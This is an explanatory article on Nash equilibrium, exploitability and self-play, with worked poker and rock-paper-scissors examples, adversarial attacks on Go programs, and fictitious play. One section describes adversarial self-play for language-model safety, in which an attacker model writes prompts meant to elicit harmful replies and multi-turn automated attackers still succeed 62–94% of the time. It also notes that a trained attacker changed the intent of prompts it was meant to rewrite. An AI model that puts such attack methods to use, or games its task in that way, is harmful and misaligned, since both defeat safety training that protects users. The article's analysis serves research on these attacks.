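# Nash Equilibrium and Exploitability as Training Targets for Self-Play

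## Games, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Self-play trains a program to play a game against current or past copies of itself, or against other programs that learn alongside it. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with play beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

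In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment stays the same, so the total reward a program can expect, its return, depends only on how the program behaves, and training increases it. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, notes that an agent with other players around it "cannot maximize its return in isolation", because its return also depends on what they do. In self-play the opponent changes with every update, so the quantity being maximised changes too. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) accordingly describes self-play as a sequence of objectives, each replaced once the learner has mastered it. One could fix the opponent, or a distribution of opponents, but then somebody has to choose it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*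 (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the right distribution may be infeasible, and that it may not exist.

A player's return against its training partner can also be a poor guide to how good the player is. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which pairs of learners trained together at laser tag, a game on a small grid in which a player scores by hitting the other with a beam of light. The training was repeated from different random seeds, and players from different runs were then paired. On the smallest map, partners who had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points per episode, while players from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of about 34%. On the largest map the loss was almost 72%. The laser-tag players had adapted to their own training partners,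 and their training returns did not show this. In two other games on the same kind of grid, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, the loss was 2% or less, presumably because those tasks needed little coordination.

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. The Nash equilibrium, one of its concepts, is a target that stays fixed as the learner changes. Exploitability measures how far the learner is from that target.

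### Policies, games and information

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each situation. A profile is one policy for each player. For two players with policies p1 and p2, J(p1, p2) is player 1's expected return.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so player 2's expected return is −J(p1, p2). Player 1 tries to maximize J and player 2 tries to minimize it. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not sum to zero, so the players' interests may partly align. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners who both stay silent about a crime serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 years each. If only one confesses, that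 one serves 1 year and the other serves 8.

A game has imperfect information if a player must act without knowing something that matters, such as the opponent's cards in Texas Hold'em. In Go, both players see everything. Simultaneous moves also count as imperfect information, as Lanctot and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors in the OpenSpiel paper. If the first player writes a move on paper and lays it face down before the second player chooses, the players move in turn. The second player still does not know the first player's move, so the game is essentially the same.

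The distinction matters for learning because hidden information can make randomness necessary. In a finite game like Go, a player can in principle reason backwards from the end to find a best move in every position, so optimal play needs no randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, any deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Rudolph and colleagues note that learning algorithms that estimate a value for each action and then take the highest cannot represent a random policy. Such algorithms fail in games like rock-paper-scissors however long they train.

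### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response to an opponent's policy is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against it. There may be several. If the opponent's policy is fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the opponent can be treated as part of the environment.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Equivalently, each player's policy is a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to confess, because confessing shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other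 does. Both would be better off if both stayed silent, but that profile is not an equilibrium because either player could gain by confessing. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another profile.

An ε-Nash equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. When ε = 0, it is an exact Nash equilibrium.

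### What the minimax theorem gives

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium is a much stronger idea. The reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

Suppose that player 1 had to announce a policy first and player 2 could then reply. The best that player 1 could secure is the maximum over p1 of the minimum over p2 of J(p1, p2). If player 2 had to announce first, player 1 would get the minimum over p2 of the maximum over p1, which can never be less. With deterministic policies there is usually a gap between the two. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, announcing a fixed move first means losing, so the two quantities are −1 and 1. The theorem is that randomisation closes the gap:

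max over p1 of min over p2 of J(p1, p2) = min over p2 of max over p1 of J(p1, p2) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. For rock-paper-scissors it is 0.

The theorem is about games in which each player makes one choice, but it also applies to finite games with many moves. Any finite sequential game has an equivalent one-shot game in which each player picks a complete plan for every situation in advance. The equivalent game is exponentially larger, as Lanctot and colleagues remark in the 2017 paper, so the equivalence is more useful for proofs than for computation. Randomising as the game goes along is guaranteed to do as well as randomising over complete plans only if players remember their own past moves.

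In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium (p1, p2) has payoff v, even if the game has many equilibria. Since p1 is a best response to p2, the payoff J(p1, p2) is the most that anyone could earn against p2, which is at least v. Since p2 is a best response to p1, J(p1, p2) is also the least that an opponent could hold p1 to, which is at most v. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) contrasts this with games that are not zero-sum, where the expected outcome cannot be pinpointed in the same way.

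The same argument shows that p1 guarantees player 1 at least v against every opponent, and that p2 holds player 1 to at most v. If p1 comes from one equilibrium and q2 from another, player 1 gets at least v because of p1 and at most v because of q2. Neither player can improve by switching, so (p1, q2) is also an equilibrium, and equilibrium policies can be paired freely. In self-play, a developer can therefore train a policy with one partner and deploy it against an unfamiliar opponent without knowing which equilibrium that opponent learned. Free pairing can fail when there are more than two players or the payoffs don't sum to zero, as a later section explains.

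An equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to do well against a weak opponent. The uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 on average against somebody who always plays rock, while always playing paper would earn 1. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a response conservative and prefer a collection of policies that lets a player both defend itself and exploit mistakes. Whether safety or exploitation matters more depends on who the opponents will be, which the theorem does not address.

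### Exploitability

A learner in the middle of training is almost never at an equilibrium, so one needs a distance. Exploitability is the average, over the players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response. For a two-player zero-sum game the formula is

exploitability(p1, p2) = [ max over p1′ of J(p1′, p2) − min over p2′ of J(p1, p2′) ] / 2.

Player 1 could gain max J(p1′, p2) − J(p1, p2), and player 2 could gain J(p1, p2) − min J(p1, p2′). The formula matches the definition because J(p1, p2) cancels when these gains are added. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when (p1, p2) is a Nash equilibrium.

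The first term in the formula, the most anyone can earn against p2, is at least the value of the game, v. The second, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold p1 to, is at most v. Exploitability is therefore half the sum of two shortfalls, one for each policy. Each shortfall is the gap between the payoff that policy guarantees and the best guarantee available to its player. Neither shortfall depends on the other player's policy, so we can speak of how exploitable a single policy is.

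If a profile has exploitability e, no player can gain more than 2e by switching, and the payoff J(p1, p2) is within 2e of v. The second bound is specific to zero-sum games. In general, an approximate equilibrium can have very different payoffs from a true one, as Murphy (2025) shows with a small matrix game in *Reinforcement Learning*.

Papers measure exploitability differently. Some report the average of the players' gains, while others report the sum, called NashConv, which is twice as large in a two-player game. Lanctot and colleagues used the sum in 2017 and noted that people call it exploitability when there are two players. The 2019 OpenSpiel paper divided the sum by the number of players. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "exploitability" for one policy's worst-case return and "total exploitability" for the sum. Poker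 papers may also use thousandths of a blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The reproduction study *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) had to convert published results to a common scale before comparing them. An unnoticed factor of two can reverse a ranking between two papers.

Rudolph and colleagues give two reasons to care about exploitability. First, a player with zero exploitability provably at least ties any opponent on average, as long as it takes each seat half of the time. Second, they observe that in complex games, policies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. One should not rely too heavily on this tendency when the opponent is actively searching for weaknesses.

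All of this depends on finding best responses, which is easy in a small game but can be very hard in a large one. The next section describes how researchers find them.

### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

If both players always play rock, the best response for either is paper, which earns 1. The maximum in the formula is therefore 1 and the minimum is −1, so exploitability is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the highest possible in this game.

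If both players choose rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each, rock earns −1/4 + 1/4 = 0, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and scissors earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Paper is the best response, so exploitability is 1/4. Against the uniform mix, every move earns 0, so neither player can gain by switching.

| Policy of both players (rock, paper, scissors) | Return against itself | Best response and what it earns | Exploitability | NashConv |
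|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | paper, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | paper, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | any move, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies draw against themselves (second column), so the average return in self-play cannot distinguish the best from the worst. A direct match does not help either, because always-rock draws on average against the uniform mix. This makes always-rock a best response to the uniform mix, so a learner that trains against a perfect opponent may settle on a highly exploitable policy and never receive a signal that anything is wrong.

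The game also shows how a learner can keep beating its previous policy without becoming less exploitable. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. A game with such a cycle is called non-transitive. A learner that starts with always-rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its current policy will play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but exploitability stays at 1.

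Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the failure of self-play to an implicit assumption that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in what they call transitive games, where each policy has a rating and the expected result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, training against any opponent raises the learner's rating. In a looser version, the result depends on the difference through a curve that flattens out at the ends, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. Self-play is especially useful here, since a much weaker opponent gives almost no learning signal and a copy of the learner is always about the right strength. They prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game between policies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and add that few games are purely one or the other. How much a learner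 needs an equilibrium as its target therefore depends on how large the cyclic part is.

### Regret

Over a full cycle, the cycling learner plays each move a third of the time, so its average policy is the uniform mix, which has exploitability 0. This is due to the symmetry of the game, and with unequal payoffs the same procedure could average to an exploitable policy. But there is a general connection between time-averaged policies and equilibrium, based on regret.

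Regret is how much more a player would have earned in past rounds with the best single fixed policy. If a player chose rock three times while the opponent chose paper, paper and scissors, the player earned −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The best fixed policy, scissors every time, would have earned 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the regret is 3. A learner is called no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

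Suppose that two learners play T rounds of a two-player zero-sum game. Player 1's average regret is the most that a fixed policy could earn against player 2's average policy, minus the average payoff actually received. Player 2's average regret is that same average payoff minus the least to which a fixed policy could hold player 1's average policy. Add them and the payoff cancels, just as it did in the formula for exploitability. What remains is

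(average regret of player 1 + average regret of player 2) / 2 = exploitability of the two average policies.

So if both learners have no regret, their average policies approach equilibrium. In a game with many moves, playing the average policy means picking one of the past policies at random before the game starts and playing it to the end. The equation guarantees convergence only for the averages. The latest policies may cycle forever, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer deploys the final policy instead of the average.

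### Three kinds of update and four roles

The learning methods in the following sections use three kinds of update. Best-response methods compute a strong reply to a fixed opponent, or to a mixture of stored ones, and then change the mixture. Regret-based methods keep a running total of how much better each action would have done and shift probability towards actions with positive regret. Gradient methods take a small step that improves the current payoff, often with a penalty that keeps the policy random or close to its previous version.

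People describe all of these as training "towards Nash equilibrium", which can mean at least four things. The ambiguity does little harm in ordinary machine learning because one quantity can fill all the roles. To train an image classifier, for example, a programmer differentiates the error, which also falls during training, settles near a minimum where training stops, and is used (on fresh images) to pick the best classifier. In self-play, different quantities can fill these roles, so later sections explain which roles equilibrium or exploitability fills in each method.

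The training loss is the function the learner differentiates to update its policy. In self-play this is normally the return against the current opponent, perhaps with a penalty added. Exploitability is awkward as a loss because it requires computing a new best response at every step. Exploitability Descent, which Lanctot and colleagues describe in the OpenSpiel paper, comes close to using it this way. Each player takes a gradient step as if the opponents were already playing their best responses. The policies themselves then converge, so there is no need to keep an average.

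A progress measure is a quantity that provably falls as training goes on. The cycling learner in rock-paper-scissors improved its return at every step, but its exploitability did not fall.

The limit is where training ends up if it runs long enough. A method may converge to an equilibrium even if exploitability rises on some steps, and the average of the policies may converge while the latest policy keeps changing.

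Exploitability can serve as a selection criterion for choosing between finished results. Rudolph and colleagues used it this way when they compared some 7,000 training runs over 350 settings of seven algorithms. One of these was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general-purpose gradient method with no term for exploitability in its loss. Such a comparison can find low exploitability in a policy even when training did not aim for it.

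## How exploitability is measured

Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response for each player. Once the policy under evaluation is frozen, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, except that it needs an exact solution. Any reward the learner misses makes the frozen policy look harder to exploit than it is. A learner that collects 90% of the achievable reward would be a success in most applications, but here the missing 10% is a measurement error.

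### Exact computation

In a small game, a computer can find the best response by visiting every position. Kuhn poker, which has only three cards (jack, queen and king), is small enough to do this by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 checks or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet, and player 1 folds or calls if player 2 bets. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

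Suppose that player 1 chooses at random between its two options. If player 1 bets, player 2 should call with the king and win 2, or fold with the jack and lose 1. With the queen, player 2 should call, because player 1 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so calling averages 0 while folding loses 1. If player 1 checks, player 2 should bet with any card, because player 1 then folds half of the time. The bet earns an average of 1.5 with the king, 0.5 with the queen and −0.5 with the jack. Player 1 bets and checks equally often, so player 2 averages 1.75 with the king, 0.25 with the queen and −0.75 with the jack, or about 0.417 per game overall. The same calculation for player 1 against a random player 2 gives 0.5. The exploitability of random play is the average of the two, 0.458. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports the same figure for its library of hidden-information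 games.

The best responder's actions can depend only on what it can see. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, it must choose one action against both the jack and the king. A program that chose separately for each would call against the jack and fold against the king, earning 0.5 when the true best is 0, and the resulting exploitability would be too high. A correct program works backwards from the end of the game. It weights the value of each position by the probability that chance and the frozen policy lead there, sums over the positions that the best responder cannot tell apart, and picks one action for the whole group, which game theorists call an information state.

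The time needed to compute exploitability by a full traversal of the game grows with the number of positions. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues needed 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a game with six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. They call the computation barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are roughly 10^14 decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has around 10^160, and for Go, which has about 10^170.

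Some games between Leduc and hold'em in size are big enough to be interesting but small enough to compute a strategy's exploitability exactly. There was little public code for them until recently, when Rudolph and colleagues released programs for five. One is Liar's Dice, where players bid on the dice that both have rolled in private. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board), played on nine cells with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

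| Game | States | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

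Some programs that measure exploitability save memory with the sequence form, which replaces the game tree with a list, for each player, of the possible sequences of that player's own observations and actions. A policy becomes a list of numbers, each giving the probability that the player makes all the choices in one sequence. To calculate the expected return, the program takes each pair of sequences, one from each player, and multiplies the payoff by the two probabilities and the probability of any dice rolls, then adds up the results. To find the best response to one player's policy, it keeps that player's numbers fixed, adds up what each of the other player's sequences would earn, and works backwards through the information states. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 3,000 states for every information state, so this takes far less memory than the tree.

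The payoff matrix would still be huge, so the programs generate payoffs as needed instead of storing them. In Liar's Dice, the dice are rolled at the start and every bid is public, so the program can evaluate all possible rolls at a public position together. For the board games, it splits the work across processor threads after the first two moves. One exact evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, which is fast enough to score thousands of finished training runs but much too slow to run after every update.

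### What small benchmarks can show

Most research still measures exploitability only in tiny games. Reddi and colleagues measure it in two of the ten games in their library, Kuhn and Leduc poker. In the other eight, they measure chips won per hand or win rate against a fixed policy they trained beforehand.

The tiny games are useful for checking that code is correct. Before running their own experiments, Rudolph and colleagues reproduced a known exploitability result for Leduc to check that they had not broken an algorithm when moving it to a different software library. The games can also reveal instability. Reddi and colleagues found that two general-purpose learners clearly beat random play in Kuhn poker but kept oscillating, which a single final score would not show.

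Results in Leduc can't show how a method will do in a large game. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the two require different skills. In Leduc, a learner meets the same few information states repeatedly and must get the probabilities there almost exactly right, whereas in a large game it never visits most information states and needs a policy that is good enough in all of them. A bad result in Leduc can therefore be misleading too. Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to estimate regrets, nearly converged in Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc. Reddi and colleagues suggest that cutting such a shallow game tree short may exaggerate the networks' errors. If so, the problem might matter less in a deeper game.

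In large games, researchers usually play programs against each other instead of measuring exploitability, but the results can have little to do with it. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc policy with A2C, a standard gradient method, and played it against a near-equilibrium policy. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game, but a best response would have won 2.39. The A2C policy was slightly more exploitable than random play. In limit hold'em, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the relationship between exploitability and match results as "indiscernible".

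### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method for poker that approximates a best response with little computation. At the start of a hand, the method treats every pair of private cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities by looking up how often the frozen policy would take that action with each pair. On its own turn, it calculates what each available action would earn if both players checked or called for the rest of the hand, and takes the action that would earn the most. It looks only one action ahead, so it doesn't need to search the game tree.

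Local best response is a legal way of playing poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its average winnings over the two seats are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Using this crude opponent, Lisý and Bowling found that existing poker programs, including those that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Always folding loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the half blind lost in one seat and the full blind lost in the other. Programs that used card abstraction, which treats different hands as if they were the same, lost over 3 big blinds per hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that the leading poker programs of that period solved a smaller, simplified game in advance. Programs without card abstraction had to allow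 only a few bet sizes, and Lisý and Bowling report that opponents can heavily exploit that as well. A program could therefore be close to equilibrium in the simplified game and still be very far from equilibrium in poker.

Local best response sometimes wins more when it can't bet at all in the early rounds, even though it has fewer options. Moravčík and colleagues explain that passing up early bets makes the pot larger later on, when the opponent's mistakes cost more. A true best response would plan for this, but local best response can't because it looks only one action ahead.

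### Learning a best response

The other approach is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning. This needs no knowledge of poker, so it works for many games. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, includes a simple version. It trains an agent against the frozen program, then estimates the program's exploitability from the result of a long match between them.

Timbers and colleagues added search. Their exploiter has a neural network that estimates how good a situation is and which actions look promising. Before each move, it samples possible hidden cards for the opponent from the exact probabilities implied by the frozen policy, then simulates many continuations (800 in the hidden-information games). The network trains on the results of the searches and the games. The exploiter can use the frozen policy's probabilities but never sees the actual hidden cards, because a true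 best response would not see them either.

The exploiter was tested on policies whose true exploitability could be calculated. The values below are NashConv, so exploitability is half of each. The hold'em results are in big blinds and come from a simplified no-limit game with four actions.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exact | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | random | 4.74 | not tested | 4.07 |
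| Leduc poker | trained with A2C | 4.78 | not tested | 4.46 |
| Liar's Dice | random | 1.56 | not tested | 1.47 |
| Liar's Dice | trained with A2C | 1.58 | not tested | 1.53 |
| No-limit hold'em | always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| No-limit hold'em | always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| No-limit hold'em | random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

The learned exploiter found at least 86% of the true exploitability in every case except the player who always calls. Local best response does very well against that player because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right. Against random play, a good exploiter has to plan several steps ahead, and local best response missed about a third of the available winnings.

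Learning a best response took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, about five million times as long as calculating it exactly, and the experiments in large games ran for a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI chips. Timbers and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when exact calculation isn't feasible.

In the chess experiments, the method failed to find weaknesses that existed. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play, and set the exploiter against copies saved at different stages of training. It learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of the copies from 100,000 steps onwards. They think this happened because the exploiter started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. The later copies were still beatable, since the researchers' program could beat the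 chess engine Stockfish only up to its fifth difficulty level, and stronger players exist.

In Go, the same method trained an exploiter that beat an AlphaZero-style program, which had won all its games against two older Go programs. The exploiter steered the game towards a nearly full board on which the program passed, with a high estimated chance of winning, and then lost under the computer scoring rule. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the program. The exploit was valid under the software's rules, but it may be weak evidence about the program's skill at Go.

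### Superhuman Go programs and learned opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, they averaged about 0.94 per game. Assuming that the adversary took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum of 1, which is the exploitability of a program that always resigns.

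The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it too, and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to repair the program in three ways. They trained it on hand-constructed positions that showed the weakness, alternated between training new adversaries and training the program against them, and replaced the network with one of a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that reliably worked were variations on the original one. Networks released since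 2024 may be more robust, but greater playing strength would be weak evidence of that. One would have to train new adversaries against them to find out.

Ratings come from games against opponents who are trying to play well. Self-play produces the same kind of opponent, so KataGo could become far stronger than any human without encountering the positions the adversaries exploited. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be a favourable case for robustness. The gap between strength and exploitability could well be larger in messier domains.

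### Equilibrium claims for language models

Some researchers now train language models in a similar way, with an attacker writing prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and a defender answering them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a single model play both roles. A separate reward model scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1. The defender maximises this score and the attacker minimises it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, which they define as safe.

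The theorem assumes that refusing to answer always scores 0. A defender can therefore guarantee a score of 0 by refusing every prompt, so the value of the game to the defender is at least 0. An equilibrium policy guarantees at least that value against every opponent, including one that always sends the same prompt, so its expected score is at least 0 on every prompt.

This guarantee covers only the defender's average score. A defender whose replies to some prompt scored 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time would average 0.35 and satisfy the theorem. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *MAGIC* and prove a stronger guarantee for subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that each prompt has a safe fallback reply that scores at least 0. If the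 defender ever gave a reply that scored below 0, it could improve by using the fallback instead, so at such an equilibrium none of its replies score below 0.

The assumption about refusals seems mild to me, or at least easy to satisfy by choosing the rewards. The problem is with the word "equilibrium". The attacker's behaviour plays no role in Wen and colleagues' proof, which relies on the defender responding optimally to every prompt. That is close to assuming the conclusion. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gives a good score, so the theorem does not cover replies that the reward model misjudges.

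Liu and colleagues call reaching the exact equilibrium challenging in practice, and Wen and colleagues call computing it generally intractable for language models. Of the four roles, equilibrium serves here as a hoped-for limit. The training loss is the reward against the current opponent plus some extra terms (for example, for using the required output format) that make the game no longer exactly zero-sum.

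Both groups measured how often attacks succeeded. In one test with adversarial prompts, Liu and colleagues reduced the success rate against a 14-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 8.0%. On the same test, Wen and colleagues reduced it from 36.5% to 2.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Automated attackers that hold a conversation over several turns succeeded far more often. After training, their success rate fell only from 76–88% to 62–80% against Liu and colleagues' three Qwen models, and from 94.9% to 85.4% against Wen and colleagues' model. These results don't contradict the theorems, which cover only a single prompt and reply, but real users can send more than one prompt.

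Wen and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attackers stopped making progress late in training, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. I think this is too generous. The comparison includes only attackers from the same training run, and KataGo would have looked just as stable in a comparison with its own earlier versions. A better test would be to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it. Liu and colleagues did something similar for another purpose, when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender and its success rate stayed high. That attacker also tended to change the intent of the prompts it had to rewrite, so anyone who uses this as a measurement would need to check that the rewritten prompts keep their original intent.

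### Choosing between policies with a lower bound

A lower bound on exploitability is enough to reject a policy if the bound is high, as when an exploiter wins 97% of its games. A low bound is much less informative, because the policy may be robust or the exploiter may have failed to find its weaknesses, as it did in chess.

Ranking two policies by a learned exploiter's scores is also risky. In simplified no-limit hold'em, the player who always calls is more exploitable than the player who always folds by 0.83 (2.33 against 1.50), but the learned exploiter's scores differ by only 0.11. A slightly weaker exploiter could have reversed the order. The risk grows when a developer picks the lowest of many scores, since this favours policies on which the exploiter happened to do badly. Rudolph and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new random seeds even though they used exact exploitability,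 because the best of many runs is partly lucky. New seeds don't help if the exploiter fails for the same reason every time.

It helps to use several exploiters and keep the highest result, which is still a valid lower bound. In the three hold'em cases, the better of the two approximations was always within about 1% of the true exploitability, although each one alone missed around 30% or more of it in one case. Those policies were very simple, and I wouldn't expect the same accuracy against strong ones.

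Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. In chess or Go, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find. When they gave their Go program more time to search, the exploiter still beat it eventually but took significantly longer. The amount of training is therefore useful for comparing beatable policies, provided they face the same exploiter with the same budget.

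## Fictitious play

The cycling learner in rock-paper-scissors replies only to its opponent's latest policy. Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown published in 1951, replies to the whole history. In round 1 each player picks any move. In every later round each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each move so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to it. The output is the pair of average policies, x for player 1 and y for player 2. Each round moves an average a little towards the newest best response:

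new average = old average + (best response − old average) / (t + 1),

where t is the number of rounds already played. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, explain that Brown proposed this as a procedure for solving zero-sum games, and that Julia Robinson proved soon afterwards, in 1951, that it works. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the two averages tends to zero.

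Robinson's theorem does not cover the moves players make in individual rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response to the opponent's past play is normally a single move, so the current policy's exploitability stays at 1 however long training lasts.

The theorem also requires both players to follow the rule. Fictitious play is not a no-regret method, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move and win every round. After t rounds the fictitious player's total payoff is −t, while the best fixed move would have earned at least 0, so the regret is at least t. But when both players use the rule, their combined regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is equivalent to Robinson's theorem, because the exploitability of the averages is half the sum of the two players' average regrets. Once training has ended, the frozen average is safe against any opponent, to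 within its exploitability.

### The continuous-time argument

The reason for convergence is easiest to see if the players move smoothly towards their best responses. Let a be player 1's best response to y, and b player 2's best response to x. In continuous time s, the averages follow

dx/ds = a − x, dy/ds = b − y.

Let W be twice the exploitability, which papers on fictitious play call the duality gap:

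W = max over p1′ of J(p1′, y) − min over p2′ of J(x, p2′) = J(a, y) − J(x, b).

Suppose for the moment that a and b stay the same. Then J(a, y) changes only because y moves towards b. Expected payoff is linear in y, so the rate of change is J(a, b) − J(a, y). In the same way, J(x, b) changes at the rate J(a, b) − J(x, b). When we subtract, J(a, b) cancels:

dW/ds = −J(a, y) + J(x, b) = −W.

The calculation holds even though the best responses change as the averages move. Let a be a best response at any given instant. Player 1's maximum payoff against y, minus a's payoff against y, is never negative and equals zero at that instant. A smooth quantity has zero slope at its minimum, so the two payoffs change at the same rate there. The same argument applies to b. The exceptions are instants at which one of the quantities has a kink, but these take up no time in total, and W does not jump at them.

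The solution is W(s) = W(0)e^(−s), so the gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the game. In fictitious play, round t moves the averages by a fraction of about 1/t, so s grows like the logarithm of t, and the gap after t rounds is W(1)/t. *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (Harris, 1998) established this rate. *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* (Hofbauer and Sorin) credits versions of the result to Brown, Harris and Hofbauer, and extends it to games with a continuum of moves in which the payoff is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, where the gap falls at least as fast. The proof also establishes the minimax theorem without assuming it, because a gap that falls to zero forces the two sides of von Neumann's equation to be equal.

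Here exploitability is a full progress measure because it falls at every moment until it reaches zero. Neither player computes it. Player 1 compares its own moves against y and player 2 compares its own moves against x, but exploitability is the difference between the two results.

### Ties in rock-paper-scissors

In practice, fictitious play takes discrete steps. Hofbauer and Sorin show that the discrete process stays close to a continuous path as the steps shrink, which proves that it converges but not how fast. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) report in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that Harris wrongly expected the discrete process to keep the 1/t rate.

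Their analysis shows that if a discrete step moves both averages a fraction η towards the best responses, and those moves are still best responses afterwards, then W is multiplied by exactly 1 − η. With η = 1/(t + 1), the product tW stays constant, as in continuous time. The argument fails when tW grows, which can happen only if a step overshoots and some other move becomes strictly better.

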